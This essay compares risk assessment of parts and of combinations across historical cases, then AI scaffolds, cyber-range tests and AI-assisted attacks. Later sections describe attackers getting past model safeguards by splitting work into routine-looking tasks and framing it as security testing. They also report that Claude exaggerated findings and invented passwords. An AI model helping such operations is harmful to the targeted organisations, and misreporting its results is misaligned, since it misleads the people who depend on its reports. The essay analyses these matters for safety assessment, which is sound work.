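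Banks then repeated the process by pooling junior claims from different deals. In the two-loan example, each junior claim fails 19% of the time. A senior claim on two of them fails only 3.6% of the time if all the loans default independently.

Investors relied on credit rating agencies to judge how safe these products were. To rate an ordinary company bond, an agency estimates the chance that one company will default. To rate a tranche, it must also estimate the chance that many borrowers will default at once, and agencies had far less experience doing this. Coval and colleagues report that about 60% of structured products nevertheless received the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. They also report that, in a set of 30 tranches underwritten by the investment bank Merrill Lynch in 2007, the agencies later downgraded 27 from AAA to "junk".

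The loans all depended on house prices. While prices rose, a borrower in Florida or Nevada who was in trouble could sell the house or take out a new loan, so defaults were rare and looked unrelated. After 2006, prices fell across most of the country, and borrowers lost both options at the same time. The agencies' records came mostly from the years when prices were rising. In the notation of the previous section, the agencies had measured R(x, s₀), where the setting s₀ is rising house prices.

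Feedback made market conditions unreliable. High ratings drew money into mortgages, which raised house prices. Rising prices kept defaults low, which made the ratings look justified. When prices fell, defaults led to forced sales and tighter lending, which pushed prices down further. Many banks had bought AAA tranches with borrowed money. As the tranches lost value, some banks had to sell assets into a falling market, much as the portfolio insurers had done.

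The parts involved in the crisis were less sound than the tranche arithmetic suggests. Many of the mortgages were bad, since lenders had stopped checking whether borrowers could repay. Banks also paid the agencies that rated their products, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. Careful checks of individual loans would have exposed many of the bad ones, but no one could have learned from them how often the senior claims would fail.

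### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The two regulators' joint findings, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), begin with a mutual fund company's order to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of S&P 500 future, worth about $4.1 billion. The company started selling at 2:32 p.m. to protect itself against a fall in the market.

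The fund company used a program that sold at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule was meant to keep sales in proportion to what the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose own programs hold contracts for only seconds or minutes, bought some of the contracts and soon began to pass them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading counted as volume, so the fund company's program could sell faster even though there were hardly any real buyers left. The whole order took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

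E-mini prices fell about 5% in 13 minutes, and arbitrage spread the fall to shares. Many automated traders stopped trading, which left some shares with almost no bids. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments before, some at a cent a share and some at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The market-wide halts that exchanges had adopted after 1987 did not apply because the overall fall was too small. A narrower safeguard worked when the Chicago exchange's system stopped E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. All of this could have happened without a faulty program like the one that ruined the trading firm Knight Capital two years later.

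The Chicago exchange disputed the importance of the order. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling. It also said that the market had clearly been weak beforehand. The regulators' timeline partly supports the exchange, because the company had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time prices reached their lowest point and sold the rest during the recovery.

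Kyle and Obizhaeva use a formula which estimates that the order would lower prices by 0.6%, compared with an actual fall of 5.1%. They suggest that the speed of selling may explain the difference. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to this practice, known as "spoofing".

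The order was clearly too small to explain the crash by its size alone. This is consistent with the volume rule and the high-frequency traders together causing most of the damage, but also with the account missing something important, such as Sarao's orders or investors' existing worries about Greek government debt. The volume rule was still a real weakness, and its designers could have found it by asking what else might raise the volume.

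### Programs that anyone can combine

In decentralised finance, or DeFi, the parts are programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single institution controls. These programs, called smart contracts, hold money and move it according to fixed rules. One might exchange two currencies and another make loans. Anyone can use them or publish a new contract that calls them, usually without asking permission. Security firms audit individual contracts, but nobody approves the combinations.

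In February 2020, a borrower took out a large loan that had to be repaid within the same transaction. The borrower used part of it to push up the price of a token on lightly traded exchanges, then offered the overpriced tokens as security to bZx, a lending service that relied on those prices, and made a profit of more than $600,000. The exchanges had worked as designed. Relying on their prices was reasonable as long as the prices were hard to move, but cheap temporary loans had made them easy to move.

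Babel, Daian and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, proposed a formal test for whether a new contract is safe to add. It rests on maximal extractable value, or MEV, which is the most that a given player could gain by choosing which transactions go into the next block of the record, putting them in a favourable order and inserting some of their own. Let s be the state of the system, meaning every existing contract and balance, and let s′ be the state after somebody adds the new contract. The contract is ε-composable for player P in state s if

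MEV(P, s′) ≤ (1 + ε) · MEV(P, s)

Adding the contract must not increase the amount P could extract by more than a small fraction, ε. If P could extract $100 before and ε is 0.05, the contract passes as long as P can extract at most $105 afterwards.

The test is valuable because it covers the whole system and does not depend on a list of known attacks. Babel and colleagues modeled four large DeFi services on the Ethereum blockchain and had software search for profitable sequences of transactions. Without being given any strategies, the software found that somebody could have extracted an average of $56 million a month. When such a search covers every possible sequence, its result is a proof about the model, which an audit of a single contract cannot provide.

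A full search takes a lot of computation, however. Ten transactions have about 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion. The proof also holds only for the player, the state and the contracts in the model. A contract that passes may fail later, after prices move or somebody publishes another contract. Two new contracts can each pass when tested alone and fail together. Even if developers test every addition in turn, the allowed increases compound, so 50 contracts that each raise MEV by 5% together raise it more than elevenfold.

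The inequality does not quite measure an interaction effect either, because it does not subtract the value that could be extracted from the new contract alone. A contract that pays $1,000 to the first person who asks would fail in the example above, even though it interacts with no other contract. A developer could correct for this by also calculating the MEV of the new contract alone.

A harder problem is that MEV measures only what one player gains. It could miss an attacker willing to lose money to destroy the system. It could also miss a wave of forced selling like the one in 1987, in which thousands of investors lose and no single player needs to profit.

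## What the historical record can and cannot show

Cases such as gunpowder, tanks, hobby drones, chemical plants, rockets and mortgages can show that assessors sometimes approve every part but miss the danger of combining them. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, because they leave out the combinations that did no harm.

### Nearly every technology is a combination

US patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, some as specific as using superconductors above a certain temperature for measurement. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn et al., 2015) examined patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77% had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%.

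These percentages depend on how finely the examiners divide technology, since broader codes would produce fewer combinations. The percentages also leave out parts that were not new, so a patent with a single code may describe a machine with hundreds of parts. *Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis that used a looser definition and found that all of the 100 historic inventions and 100 major discoveries it examined were combinations.

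The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), argues that invention works by combining existing technologies. Satellite navigation, for example, combines satellites, computer chips, radios and atomic clocks. Even when inventors exploit a new physical effect, as they did with radar, they need existing devices to capture it.

Knowing that something is a combination therefore says almost nothing about whether it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a combination is dangerous are

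overall odds of danger × P(combination | dangerous) / P(combination | harmless)

If every dangerous technology is a combination, and so are 77% of harmless ones, then learning that a technology is a combination multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 1/0.77, or about 1.3. Odds of 1 in 1,000 become 1.3 in 1,000. With the more recent share of 88%, they become 1.14 in 1,000.

A large interaction effect is a stricter requirement, but an assessor can't use it as a warning sign because it is what she is trying to find out. If she looks for large interactions in usefulness instead, she will find them everywhere. For example, an electric current, a filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb are far more useful combined in a lamp than separately.

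The patent record gives a better reason to watch combinations. Until about 1870, new classification codes accumulated about as fast as patents. Examiners have added relatively few codes since then, yet about 60% of patents still combine codes in a new way, as they have for almost 200 years. If most new abilities come from new combinations, most new dangers probably do too, even though nearly all new combinations are harmless. Assessors should therefore examine combinations, but they need some other way to choose which ones.

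### The combinations that came to nothing

Arthur and a colleague, Wolfgang Polak, simulated invention on a computer. They started with one simple logic circuit and let the program wire copies together at random. Whenever a new circuit met a need on a list, it became a building block for further attempts. Most combinations met no need, but after about a quarter of a million steps, the program had built an eight-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator.

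Hundley thinks there have probably been as many failed military revolutions as successful ones. In the 1950s American engineers had the reactor technology for a nuclear-powered aircraft, but the engine was too heavy to fly. Later engineers built electromagnetic guns that fired small projectiles at several kilometres per second but sometimes needed new barrel parts after every shot. In 1870 the French put machine guns on artillery carriages and placed them among their field guns, where the longer-ranged Prussian artillery destroyed them. In 1914 German troops instead used machine guns from dug-in positions and stopped an Allied advance.

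Hundley's ratio is a judgement rather than a count, and it covers only ideas that somebody took seriously. The share of all combinations that come to nothing is surely much higher.

These failures matter because a list of disasters can show how often the parts had passed inspection, but an assessor needs to know how often packages that pass go on to cause a disaster. Suppose inspectors check the parts of 1,010 packages. In 1,000 of them every part passes, and five of these later cause a disaster. In the other ten some part fails, and five of these cause a disaster too. A historian who studies the ten disasters will find that the inspectors missed half of them. But a package that passed had a 0.5% chance of disaster, and one that failed had a 50% chance, so the inspections were very informative. The CSB found that half of its 167 chemical accidents involved substances outside the OSHA rule,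 which likewise doesn't show how likely those substances were to cause an accident.

Selection can also make combinations look safer than they are. If a chemical release doesn't ignite, historians have no disaster to study, even though the same release might kill thousands on another day.

Ariane 5 is enough to show that a system can be unsafe even when each part meets its specification, however many similar systems caused no harm. The historical cases are also good evidence of how a danger can arise, especially when investigators reproduced the failure, as they did with Ariane's software, but they are poor evidence of how common such failures are.

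### Hindsight

Everyone who studies these cases knows how they ended, which may make the dangers look more obvious than they were. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes a test of this. Students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read no ending, while others read one of four possible endings, which Fischhoff presented as true whether it was or not. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been.

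Reading an ending raised the average probability people gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the estimate for a British victory rose from 34% to 57%. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important to students. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Similarly, the decision to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of a requirements document stands out now because the rocket exploded.

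Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a success in 2021 with 890 people and failures in 2024 and 2025. For historical cases, the greater worry is probably that hindsight changes which facts seem relevant, because anyone who describes a case has to choose which facts to include. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) adds that people who underestimate how much they have to learn from the past may often be surprised in the future.

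Documents written before the harm, such as the Luftwaffe's assessment of July 1940 and Boeing's "major" rating, are still good evidence that assessors saw no special danger. They are weaker evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, because that depends on what people would have concluded if they had looked harder.

Hundley is fairly optimistic about foreseeing military revolutions. Supporters of a new way of fighting usually have to argue for it and experiment with it in public, and Hundley knows of only two twentieth-century revolutions without these early signs, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft. The German army, for example, began experimenting with tanks in the early 1920s. But ideas that fail can produce the same signs. Hundley therefore recommends permanently collecting new ideas, even far-fetched ones, discarding those that are physically impossible and following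 the rest for years. It would still be hard to judge which ideas will work, since many German generals doubted the blitzkrieg until their own tanks broke through at Sedan.

### The Nth Country Experiment

These problems weaken the conclusions we can draw from the cases. The case of nuclear weapons suggests that assessing one component can sometimes be enough.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Analysts called the possible spread of nuclear weapons to more and more countries the "Nth country problem". In May 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to see how far a country could get toward building a nuclear weapon without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the main declassified records. They include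 the laboratory's own account, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), but government reviewers have removed most of its technical content.

Under the rules, a few well-trained people had to design a credible weapon using only unclassified sources. They could request calculations and other technical help, but only in writing, so that nobody would give them hints through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". They also had to assume that someone could make any material in any shape. This last rule excluded manufacturing and procurement, so the experiment tested only one component, the knowledge needed for a design.

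David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics, started half-time. Robert Selden, another recent graduate, joined them full-time in March 1965. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden knew that TNT was an explosive but almost nothing else about explosives. The laboratory had planned for the experiment to last one year, but it ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test, after about three person-years of work.

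### Did the design work?

Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the report, later told officials that the experiment had succeeded. A State Department notice from the time also calls the design workable. Decades afterwards, Dobson recalled Frank saying that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The laboratory's written critique was less enthusiastic. Two laboratory physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the design with computer programs the three men did not have and got results that disagreed with two of the men's predictions. They concluded that confidence in the expected yield, or explosive power, was unwarranted. They also noted that the three had chosen their approach partly because they found the problem more appealing, whereas a real government might have wanted quick results.

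Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, relied heavily on this critique in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He argued that there was no evidence of success and that the phrase about Hiroshima was too vague to mean much. Records released since then weaken the first point, because Frank plainly calls the experiment a success in them. But a design can be workable even if its designers cannot predict its yield, so Frank and the critics may both have been right. The relevant calculations are still secret, and nobody built the weapon.

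The result also depended on who took part. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory selected its staff strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Frank also rejected the popular idea that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper, because understanding is much harder to transfer than documents. The Archive connects this to tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and from colleagues. The experiment showed that three very able people could design a weapon on paper without much of this skill, but it did not show that they could manage without it in a workshop.

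A real country would also have had some advantages. Its designers could have discussed their ideas with colleagues, which Frank calls a vital form of feedback that the three men lacked. The three men spent a good deal of time wording their written requests and interpreting the replies.

### The bottleneck component

Frank's report names making the fissile material and designing the weapon as two major technical problems for a country that wants nuclear weapons. The experiment suggested that a small, talented team could largely solve the design problem. Making the material was a far bigger problem. An appendix estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred, so each year of production would take roughly a hundred times as much labour as the whole design had taken.

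Fissile material is therefore a bottleneck component. A country cannot build a nuclear weapon without it, so the chance that the country builds one is no higher than the chance that it gets the material. An assessor who knows how likely the country is to get the material can set an upper limit on the risk without knowing how good its physicists are or what is in its libraries. The same method works for any combination of technologies with a necessary component, as long as the assessor is sure that the component has no substitute.

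This is a strong argument for assessing components, and much of the dispute about AI is over whether the model is a bottleneck in this sense. A bottleneck also makes control practical. Governments could not withdraw two decades of published physics, but they could watch for a few large and expensive plants. Readers of a test of the physicists with their library would have overestimated the immediate danger if they had forgotten what the test's rules left out.

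The later record fits this argument, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. But it doesn't prove that scarce material was the reason. Several countries that could have produced the material decided not to, often because they had a powerful ally or had signed a treaty. The limit set by scarcity is also only as reliable as the controls on the material, and once the design is within reach, those controls are almost the only barrier left.

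### The cases side by side

In the comparison below, a danger counts as foreseeable if someone who asked the right question could have found the relevant facts beforehand. The answers in each column are judgements. The parts nearly always looked ordinary because most of the cases were chosen on that condition. Bottlenecks are rare partly for the same reason, since people seldom regard a scarce and necessary part as ordinary. The other two columns are less affected by how the cases were chosen, but more prone to hindsight bias.

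Testing the combined technologies together looks most promising in cases where someone could have built the combination, or a good imitation of its surroundings, at modest cost. The 1987 stock market crash looks like the least promising case, because it depended on how thousands of investors would react to real losses.

| Case | Did the parts look ordinary? | Was one part a bottleneck? | Was the danger foreseeable? | Would a test of the whole have revealed it? |
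|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | Mostly | Unclear | No, alchemists probably found it by accident | Yes, at once |
| German attack on France, 1940 | Yes, France had similar equipment | No | Partly | Partly, since exercises could time orders but not predict French plans |
| British air defence, 1940 | Mostly, though radar was new | Not by 1940 | Yes, German signals staff knew roughly how it worked | Yes, but Germany could not run one |
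| Islamic State drones | Yes, except the munition | No | Yes, in outline | Yes |
| Strike on Russian air bases, 2025 | Yes, except the munitions | No | In outline | Only if the test included the trucks |
| Reactive chemicals | Often | No | Usually, from published literature | Usually, under the plant's conditions |
| Ariane 5 | Yes | No | Yes, from the planned trajectory | Yes, and a bench test would have been enough |
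| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, with realistic faults and typical crews |
| Crash of 1987 | Yes | No | Partly, though nobody could put numbers on it | Probably not |
| Mortgage securities, 2008 | Mostly, though many loans were bad | No | Partly | Yes, if the test assumed falling house prices |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Yes | No | Partly | Possibly, in a simulation with other trading programs |
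| bZx, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably, with an automated search |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes, fissile material | Yes | Yes, but assessing the material already gave a ceiling |

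## How much additions to a model change what AI can do

An AI package is much easier to study than a battle or a market crash, because researchers can test the same model with and without an addition, or run the same test on a newer model, as often as their budget allows. Published estimates of how much the additions matter vary widely, partly because the studies measured different things.

### Six models in three scaffolds

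Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, kept the models fixed and varied the scaffold. The six models were versions available in February 2026: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They answered questions from four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions:

- BBQ asks about short passages that might tempt a biased reader to jump to a conclusion. If the passage doesn't settle the question, the right answer is that nobody can tell.
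- TruthfulQA asks about things that many people get wrong.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which the study combines, check whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound bad.
- The sycophancy benchmark asks for opinions after the user has expressed one, and counts an answer as safe if it resists the pressure to agree.

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, let the model reason in up to five rounds and use a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the question. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the original copy could revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model split the question into smaller ones, separate copies called workers answered them, and the model combined their answers.

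When the models answered directly, 75.9% of their answers were safe. The share was 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic, so neither made much difference on average. With map-reduce it was 68.6%, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The averages hide large differences between models. The changes below are in percentage points, and Gemini's figures leave out the sycophancy questions.

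| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Opus scored 18 points higher than Llama when both answered directly, but only 2 points higher under map-reduce. DeepSeek scored 3 points higher than Llama directly, but 13 points lower under map-reduce. A company that chose DeepSeek over Llama based on their direct scores and then used map-reduce would have picked the less safe system. On the sycophancy questions alone, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

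### How much of the change came from the questions

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, half had options when they reached the scaffold, but only 8 of the 423 requests it sent to workers included any. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final step had to match their answers to options the workers had never seen.

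The format of a question affects safety scores even without such a scaffold. Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Their open-ended scores were higher by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so some of each gap may come from the scoring.

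Gringras tested how much of the map-reduce loss came from the missing options by putting them back into every worker's instructions and rerunning 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama. Across the five models, 854 of 1,000 answers were safe when the models were asked directly, 681 with map-reduce, and 784 with map-reduce and the options restored, so restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss. The test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of format, because the new instructions also told the workers to consider the options.

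On these two benchmarks, more than half of the apparent damage came from a scaffold that dropped part of the question. A company whose scaffold loses part of its customers' instructions will get bad answers too, but this fault is weak evidence that map-reduce makes a model more biased or less truthful in general.

The critic's effect also varied by type of question, which its small average effect doesn't show. On BBQ questions that the passage doesn't settle, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. On questions that the passage does answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A component added for safety can thus make the package slightly more cautious where caution is right and much less useful elsewhere. Changing only the wording of instructions can also lower accuracy. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of steps the same but made the review instructions more aggressive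 about bias. Accuracy on BBQ fell for all six models, including by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral.

Gringras calculates that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. These shares depend on what the experimenter varied, so they don't show that scaffolds hardly matter. The benchmarks differed greatly in difficulty, while all three scaffolds were mild, and none let a model browse the web, run programs or send email. The study measured how scaffolds change a model's answers, not what people could do with a model and scaffold together. Gringras also cites an evaluation of 750 tasks for AI agents that act in a physical or simulated world, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

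The exact figures also call for some caution. Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding Opus reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main result still holds. During the study, Gringras also found a small programming error in the scoring that had created a false gap of 48 points, far larger than the average effect of any scaffold.

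### Language models with program-testing tools

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair security flaws in software. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the competition, explains that the systems had to use language models and work on real C and Java projects without human help. Most also used ordinary program-testing tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash.

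Fuzzers and language models complement each other. A fuzzer can prove that a program crashes but can't write a repair. A language model can write a plausible repair or guess where a flaw might be. It is often wrong, but running the program exposes the wrong guesses.

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 repairs for flaws of this kind, though the maintainers of one project had found and fixed theirs at about the same time. The systems took an average of 45 minutes per repair.

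DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but the cost per flaw was much higher. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that $152 is the cost of one success, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, a correct assessment of a bug report, or a set of these. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. Total spending, excluding the teams' salaries, was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. That may still be cheap for a serious flaw.

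Only $82,000 of the total, or 23%, paid for language models. The rest paid for other computing, such as running the testing tools. But spending is a poor guide to what each part contributed, and DARPA's totals don't include results for either the tools or the models alone, so we can't calculate an interaction effect. The systems had improved greatly since the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%, but the models, the teams' own software and the tasks had all changed since then.

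The finalists' systems were also useful outside the competition. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that DARPA offered the teams further prizes for working on important open-source software, and that the teams had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026.

### The same tests with newer models

Other testers have kept the tasks the same and changed the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Astra, on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. On a separate set of longer scenarios, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

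If Irregular used the same scaffold for both, these increases are due to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough or that differences of a few points are noise. The increases are much larger than a few points.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, makes similar comparisons on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The institute also reports how far each model got with different processing budgets, up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), because the budget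 is also part of the package.

A modest increase in the average number of steps completed raised the rate of complete attacks from zero to 30%. We expect jumps like this when an attack needs every step to work. If each of 32 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If a better model raises that probability to 0.99, the success rate rises to 72%. A test that reports only complete attacks can therefore show almost no progress for several generations of models, followed by a sudden jump.

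### Three models on one harder network

The clearest jump so far came in December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

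GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Constantin reports a median time and cost per success of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds, though not proof that it always does, because a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of such a record.

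Three conditions made the task easier. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or block such work. The simulated company had no security team watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model more access than the institute had intended.

These conditions matter a great deal for judging the danger to a real company, but they affect the comparison between models in different ways. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report on the tests, confirms that safeguards were off for all three models, so safeguards can't explain why two succeeded and one failed. The results apply best to someone who has bypassed the safeguards or has a copy of the model without them, and less well to an ordinary customer.

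The lack of defenders could have exaggerated the gap. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. A model could therefore make easily detected mistakes for hours without penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was already zero, so defenders could have reduced only the newer models' rates. A real security team would also have some time to notice an attack that takes 15 hours.

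The effect of the setup error is the hardest to judge. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, the error alone can't explain the difference. But the newer models may have been strong enough to exploit that access when the older one was not, and they might have failed without it. Someone would have to correct the error and repeat the runs to find out.

The result still shows that, under these conditions, changing the model was enough to make the attacks succeed. The older model never broke into the network, and its replacement nearly always did. This effect is much larger than that of any scaffold in Gringras's study, but the two aren't directly comparable. Gringras counted safe answers to short questions, where extra tools had little to add, while the institute counted complete attacks, which fail if one step is missing. A fair comparison would test weaker and stronger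 models, each with both poor and rich sets of hacking tools, and neither experiment did this.

Constantin also reports that the newer models built or repaired their own tools during the attacks, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. This makes it harder to assess a package from a list of its parts. Unlike a German tank crew in 1940, which could not have made a radio on the way to Sedan, a capable enough model can write some of the software its package lacks.

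### An espionage campaign with common tools

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to spy on organisations abroad. The group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions in each attack.

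The group relied mostly on common, publicly available security-testing tools and wrote little custom software. It contributed the scaffold that connected Claude to these tools and kept it working through one task after another. It also presented the work as legitimate security testing and divided it into small tasks that each looked routine. An assessor who examined the tools or Claude's answers one at a time would have found much less to worry about than one who saw the whole operation.

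Anthropic is the main source for this account, and it had an interest in showing both that its model was powerful and that its security staff were alert. It did admit that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. The campaign also had no comparison group. A well-funded state could have attacked the same targets with more staff, so the AI may have added speed and scale more than any new ability.

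Dividing work among several AI models can defeat assessment in a similar way. In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt found that people could misuse models in combination even when each model was safe by itself.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency's history and, like the FBI, blames North Korea. According to Binance's account, summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the operation began in June. The thieves used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and eventually drained the money through a third engineer's computer.

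Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the theft was new because the victim used AI, not because the attackers did. On 20 October the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Segal considers the other steps traditional and said none of them required a model. They included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused login details and an overly broad permission.

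In Segal's argument, the danger lies in the victim's package rather than the attacker's. Binance presumably installed the tool to help its staff, and tests of the model inside it might have found nothing wrong. The risk depended on what the tool could reach and who could give it instructions, both of which could change without any change to the model. Segal thinks this is the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI.

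The argument has limits. The thieves may have used AI in the other steps even though none required it, since a language model would be useful for posing as a recruiter. They might also have found another way to the two computers, in which case Binance's tool saved them time but wasn't necessary for the theft. And Segal's company sells a product for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal benefits when other companies worry about fake job interviews.

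Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, puts more weight on the attackers' AI. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he told the Oxford Union that AI was helping the people behind the crypto industry's constant thefts. Zhao was describing hacking in general and Segal one particular theft, so both could be right. A company that accepted both views would have to assess the AI systems it had installed and those that outsiders might use against it.

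## Should the model or the package be assessed?

Cases like the Binance theft support the view that assessors should concentrate on packages. The argument for this view needs four premises:

1. The harm an AI model does depends on what surrounds it.
2. Tests of the model alone misjudge that harm.
3. Assessors can identify the important packages and test them in time.
4. For the same effort, testing packages reduces risk more than testing models.

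Someone could agree that a model's surroundings matter and that model tests miss them, but still prefer to test models because package tests might come too late or cost too much.

### Harm depends on what surrounds the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this premise in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024). They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

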